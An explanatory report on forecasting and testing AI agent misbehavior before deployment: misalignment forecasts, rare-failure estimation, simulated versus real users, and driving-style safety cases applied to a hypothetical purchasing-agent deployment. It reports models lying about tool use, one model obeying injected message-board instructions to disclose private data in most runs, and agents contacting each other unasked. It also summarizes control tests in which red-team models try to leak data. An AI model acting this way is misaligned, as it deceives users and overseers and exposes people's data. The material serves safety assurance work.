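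Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The forecasts were clearly worse for six misbehaviors related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times those for the other categories, but they also report an average error of a factor of 3.6 across all misalignment categories. The two figures can't be on the same scale, because these six misbehaviors make up most of the categories, so the size of the difference is unclear.

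The forecasts were probably weaker because most WildChat conversations are short and few involve tools. An outside auditor also usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Behaviors too rare to observe

Deployment simulation can't measure misbehaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

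Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures before any test shows one. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimate this probability for every test query and look at how it grows among the riskiest queries as the number of queries rises. Let q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which others have used to estimate crashes from near-misses, suggests that for large n

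−ln q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries. Suppose that q is 0.0001 for one query in 100 and 0.001 for one in 1,000. Then −ln q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase, q is about 0.02 for one query in 100,000. The developer can therefore expect that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the dangerous answer about 2% of the time, even if no test has produced it yet.

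Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They checked the forecasts against larger sets of queries written by a language model, not real use, and they assumed that the kind of query would stay the same. An attacker who learns from each refusal would break that assumption, as would a supplier's agent that keeps rewording a request.

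### Simulated users and real ones

Testing an agent beyond a single reply requires someone to answer it, and many benchmarks use a language model as the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulated customers with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. The best simulated customer scored 76.0 on a scale of similarity to human behavior and feedback, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

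The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the information at the start, seldom showed frustration, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might have objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. However, the people were paid to play a role, and real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

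In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with real customer conversations at the Brazilian bank Nubank. It covers four versions of a card-delivery agent, all of which the bank had already used, with 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation that high could easily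 arise by chance.

The simulated customers wrote at least 200 words in 15% of conversations, compared with 0.1% for real customers. Bank staff who read a mixture of 100 real and simulated conversations classified 77 correctly. A simulation can therefore be easy to recognize and still rank most versions correctly, but a simpler simulator in the same study ranked the best version last.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor to this agent. In a live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the successor than with the old agent. This is weak evidence that the simulation predicts live behavior, because it had compared versions of the successor with one another and not with the old agent. As with Waymo, no rejected versions were in use for comparison. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

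### When the other participants react

OpenAI's main forecasts stop after one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But that result comes from chat. In a group of agents, the harm may depend on what the other agents do next.

The purchasing company could apply the method to traces from its pilot. It would cut each trace at a random message to the purchasing agent and have a new version of the agent take the next step. Some traces would end just after supplier A's late price increase, and from these the company would learn how often the new version forwards the higher price under the old approval. If the new version objects instead, the simulation ends there, so the company wouldn't learn whether the supplier's agent would reword its demand or whether the new version would give in the third time it is asked.

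The traces also depend on how the old version behaved. Suppose it always asked suppliers to guarantee their price, so late price increases came up in only 0.5% of orders. If the new version mishandles 10% of these increases, the forecast failure rate is 0.05% of all orders. But if the new version doesn't ask for a guarantee, late increases might come up in 10% of orders, making the real rate 1%. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 20, even with perfect grading and perfectly simulated tools. In OpenAI's data, changed usage never caused an error of more than a factor of about 2.5, but those users were people moving between similar models.

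Simulated suppliers that reply could reveal some of these problems. However, the comparisons with human users all involve one agent serving one customer, so they don't show whether errors shrink or grow when several agents respond to one another.

OpenAI has begun to test contact between agents. In one test from the Astra system card, an agent doing a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. The messages were written in advance, so no other agent tried a new argument when Astra ignored them. OpenAI says its tests don't measure whether agents working for the same user contact one another, although its staff had seen this happen in internal testing.

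## How would the argument run for a deployment of several interacting agents?

To rely on the six premises of a scenario coverage argument, a company must first connect each one to evidence and address objections to it. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators are starting to require safety cases for automated driving, and the purchasing company could write one for its agents.

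### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the reasons the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a developer claims that its car avoids every avoidable collision when another car cuts in on a dry motorway. The evidence is 10,000 simulated cut-ins without such a collision. This evidence supports the claim because the simulated cut-ins cover the real ones and the simulated brakes work like real brakes. That reason is itself a claim, so it needs its own evidence, such as braking tests on a track.

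Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that breaks the argument. A defeater can contradict the claim, as when the car hits a van that cuts in on a test track. It can undermine the evidence, for instance if 3,000 of the runs turn out to have used older software. It can also break the link between the evidence and the claim. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the 10,000 results are genuine but no longer support the claim, though it may still be true.

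The developer can respond by gathering more evidence, changing the car or narrowing the claim. For example, if nobody tested cut-ins at night, the developer can restrict the system to daylight.

### The place of scenarios in driving assurance

The UN's assessment method for automated driving is called "multi-pillar" because it combines several sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | What it adds |
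|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of runs, including dangerous ones |
| Track tests | A comparison of the simulation with a physical car |
| Road tests | Events that are missing from the scenario set |
| Audit | A check on how the manufacturer finds hazards and manages changes |
| Monitoring after release | Failures and changes in traffic that appear only in use |

The European SUNRISE project built its Safety Assurance Framework on this method. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the framework's stages: creating scenarios, allocating them to tests, running the tests, evaluating the results, deciding whether the system is safe enough, and monitoring it in service. Coverage is one of six kinds of scenario metric that can support the safety decision, along with criticality and exposure. De Gelder and colleagues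 say that researchers still need to validate and standardize these metrics and find ways to combine them, so a developer can put a coverage figure into the framework without knowing how high it should be.

### What the rules require

A UN forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two versions. One is a binding regulation for the EU, Japan and other places that approve vehicle types before sale. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, when the six-month period for governments to object ends. The other is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, each of which decides whether to write it into its own law.

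Both versions require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment to the template that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, objects that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise unless someone independent evaluates it. It also wants regulators to explain how they will measure equivalence to a careful driver, since that driver is hypothetical.

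A binding 2022 European Commission regulation requires scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and their parameters shouldn't be limited to values already in databases. Assessors may set minimum coverage thresholds, but the provision gives no figure. They also choose the combinations of test parameters themselves, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for the tests it expects.

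If a car depends on remote help, the test scenarios have to include failures of that help. Testing one car with no remote operator available would meet this requirement, but it wouldn't reproduce the backlog that Waymo's fleet created during the San Francisco outage.

Manufacturers can't obtain EU approval from simulation alone. They have to compare simulated results with physical tests, and the authority assesses the simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. This assessment determines the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may rely on the simulation.

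EU rules also cap registrations of each driverless vehicle type at 1,500 a year, which limits how many vehicles a mistake can affect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the cap for automated valet parking first. It limits these vehicles to 30 km/h and adds test scenarios for parking areas.

### Safety cases and test guidance for AI

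*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: it is incapable of causing one, safeguards would stop it, it behaves well even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisors judge it to be safe. The paper recommends assessing each part of a system first, then the risks from how the parts interact.

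*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of a single agent that might leak an AI company's confidential data. A team of testers builds versions of the model that try to leak the data, and the company measures how well its safeguards stop them. This argument relies on testing against a determined opponent instead of a catalog of situations. Neither paper claims to have covered a defined set of interactions between agents.

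Guidance on testing whole systems doesn't make such a claim either. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to list all relevant topics, failure modes and difficulty levels, then choose test cases from each. It recommends reproducing the real system's tools and memory, but doesn't recommend covering message orders or mixtures of agents. Reid and colleagues focus on interactions, but describe their techniques as a toolkit rather than an exhaustive framework.

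### The purchasing company's safety case

Suppose the company wants its purchasing and payment agents to handle 200 orders a month from suppliers A and B. It defines a serious failure as a payment of at least $1,000 that nobody with the authority approved. It wants 95% confidence in its main claim, which is that fewer than 5% of months will contain a serious failure.

**Operating domain.** The company claims that the purchasing agent can receive messages only from the two suppliers' sales agents, the payment agent and the manager. Network settings and pilot logs can support this claim. But a sales agent can write anything, such as that its company has merged with another and payments should go to a new account, and no description of the domain will anticipate every such message. The company can respond by making sales agents fill in a form with an item, quantity, price and expiry date, and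 sending everything else to an employee. This smaller domain can be described accurately, but the agents can no longer bargain freely, which may have been part of the reason for using them.

**Scenario coverage.** With the form in place, the company can claim to have tested every possible order of events within one purchase. Suppose both suppliers have sent their first quotes and each may revise its quote up to twice. The company then approves one quote and pays once, always in that order. With a revisions from supplier A and b from supplier B, the number of possible orders is

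(a + b + 2)! / (a! × b! × 2!)

Adding this up for zero, one or two revisions from each supplier gives 181, few enough to test them all. Without a limit on revisions, the list would be infinite.

The strongest objection is that a failure may depend on something outside the purchase being tested, such as an agent's memory of an earlier purchase. Testing every permission and handover in the workflow would not rule out such a failure. To reduce this risk, the company can clear the purchasing and payment agents' memories before each purchase and limit how many purchases await the manager at once. It can't clear the sales agents' memories, so its simulation has to include sales agents that learn.

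**Pass criteria.** A program compares each payment with the approvals, and the company claims that this program catches serious failures. To test the claim, the company plants 100 known failures in recorded traces, such as a $10,400 purchase split into two orders. Even if the program finds all 100, it could still miss up to 3% of failures like these. It will also miss harms that nobody thought to check for. For example, the purchasing agent might tell supplier B the highest price the company would accept, and every payment would still match its approval. Employees therefore review 60 randomly chosen purchases a month. If a problem affects 5% of purchases, they have about a 95% chance of reviewing at least one affected purchase, though they still have to recognize the problem.

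**Test results.** The company claims that the version it will release completed 59 simulated months, the number calculated earlier, without a serious failure. But it may have tried several versions before one passed. A version that has a serious failure in 5% of months still has about a 5% chance of completing 59 months without one. If the company tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

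The company should therefore decide in advance how many versions it will put through the final test. If it allows three, each needs 80 clean months instead of 59 to keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. Someone outside the development team should also choose the final scenarios and keep them secret, or the developers may fix only the cases they have seen.

The simulation claim is that simulated sellers cause failures at least as often as real ones. To check this, the company can run a trial in which the purchasing agent handles real quotes but an employee makes every payment, then compare the agent's mistakes with those in simulation. OpenAI's forecasts were sometimes far off even for single chat replies, so the company should allow for large forecasting errors.

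A trial like this also can't show how suppliers would exploit the agent's mistakes, because the employee corrects those mistakes before any money moves. The company needs to test the agent with simulated suppliers instructed to exploit its approvals, and then start the release with small payments.

**Frequencies.** Based on its pilot, the company claims that late price increases occur in at most 3% of purchases, or about six a month. The suppliers' agents may learn to use them more often, so the company can count them and stop automatic payments when it reaches 12 in a month. If the true share stays at 3%, this will happen by chance in about one month in 50. If the share rises to 20%, the count will reach 12 after about nine days. The company could have lost money by then, so it also needs a limit on the size of payments.

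The company can simplify much of this argument by having ordinary software, rather than an agent, make the final check and refuse any payment above the approved price. A late price increase would then delay the purchase but could not cause an overpayment, as long as the agents can't change the approval record. The company would still need scenario tests for failures that a simple rule can't detect, such as a purchase split into parts that look unrelated.

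### Releasing the agents in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend increasing exposure gradually. The purchasing company could use three stages.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend payments, which an employee makes | 200 purchases with no more mistakes than the simulation predicted |
| 2 | Make payments of up to $2,000 | 600 purchases without a serious failure |
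| 3 | Make payments of up to $10,000, or more if the manager approves | None, but monitoring continues |

These stages limit losses and can reveal a badly wrong simulation, but they can't confirm the main claim. If 5% of months contain a serious failure and each month has 200 purchases, about one purchase in 3,900 goes seriously wrong. By the 3 / F rule, 600 clean purchases only rule out failure rates above one in 200, about 20 times that rate. Confirming the claim from real purchases would take nearly five years, with nothing changing in that time.

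The company therefore has to specify which changes void the argument. These should include a new model, tool, permission or instructions for either of its own agents, a new sales agent at either supplier, a third supplier, and more than 200 purchases a month. After any of these, the agents go back to stage 1 until the company has checked which parts of the argument still hold. For example, the data on late price increases might still be valid after the company adds a new payment tool, but would not be after a supplier starts using a new sales agent.

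The company controls most of these changes, but a supplier could replace its sales agent without telling anyone. The company can use the contract to require notice of such changes and allow only sales agents with a registered digital key to connect. But the key identifies only the supplier, who could use it with a different model. Monitoring might reveal the change, but only after the new agent has begun to behave differently.

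### Closed and open deployments

In a closed deployment, one operator controls every agent, as would happen if the company's factory bought parts from its own warehouse and the company ran the agents on both sides. In an open deployment, any seller's agent can join. The arrangement with suppliers A and B is in between, because the company knows who the sellers are but doesn't control their agents.

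| Premise | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| The domain description is correct | The company can inspect every agent's instructions and tools | A form restricts what sellers send, but not who they are or what they want |
| The scenarios cover the domain | The company knows every participant before testing | New kinds of sellers can join after testing |
| The criteria catch harm | People have to look for harms that nobody listed | The same, but some sellers also try to hide the harm |
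| The system passes | The tests include the agents that will be in use | The tests include only the sellers that the testers imagined |
| The simulation matches reality | The real agents can take part in it | Nobody has records of sellers that haven't joined yet |
| The company knows the frequencies | They change mainly when the company changes something | Sellers can change them at will |

In a closed deployment, the company can put copies of the actual warehouse agents into its simulation, which is an advantage over car developers, who have to imitate human drivers. The tools and incoming data still have to be realistic, and the agents can still all make the same mistake.

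In the open case, the premise about frequencies fails first. One seller could register 1,000 agents that all raise their prices after approval, making a once-rare event the most common one. A seller can also search for weaknesses. Suppose the purchasing agent mishandles one combination of price and timing in 10,000. An honest seller will rarely come across it, but a seller that tries 1,000 combinations a day should find it in about ten days and can then use it every time.

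The premises about coverage and simulation fail as well, because the company cannot list or simulate sellers it knows nothing about. Testing with honest sellers does not make up for this, as Microsoft's simulated market showed.

Public roads are open too, since a car developer doesn't choose the other drivers. But those drivers need licenses, can't change how a car moves, and seldom gain anything from a crash, whereas a dishonest seller gains from the purchasing agent's mistakes.

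For an open deployment, the company would do better to claim a limit on its losses than a failure rate. It could admit five new sellers a week and have its payment software cap what it pays each one before the goods arrive at $500. New sellers that never deliver could then cost it at most $2,500 a week, even if all five belong to the same person. To support this claim, it has to test the payment software and the check that goods have arrived, but it doesn't have to predict what the sellers will write.
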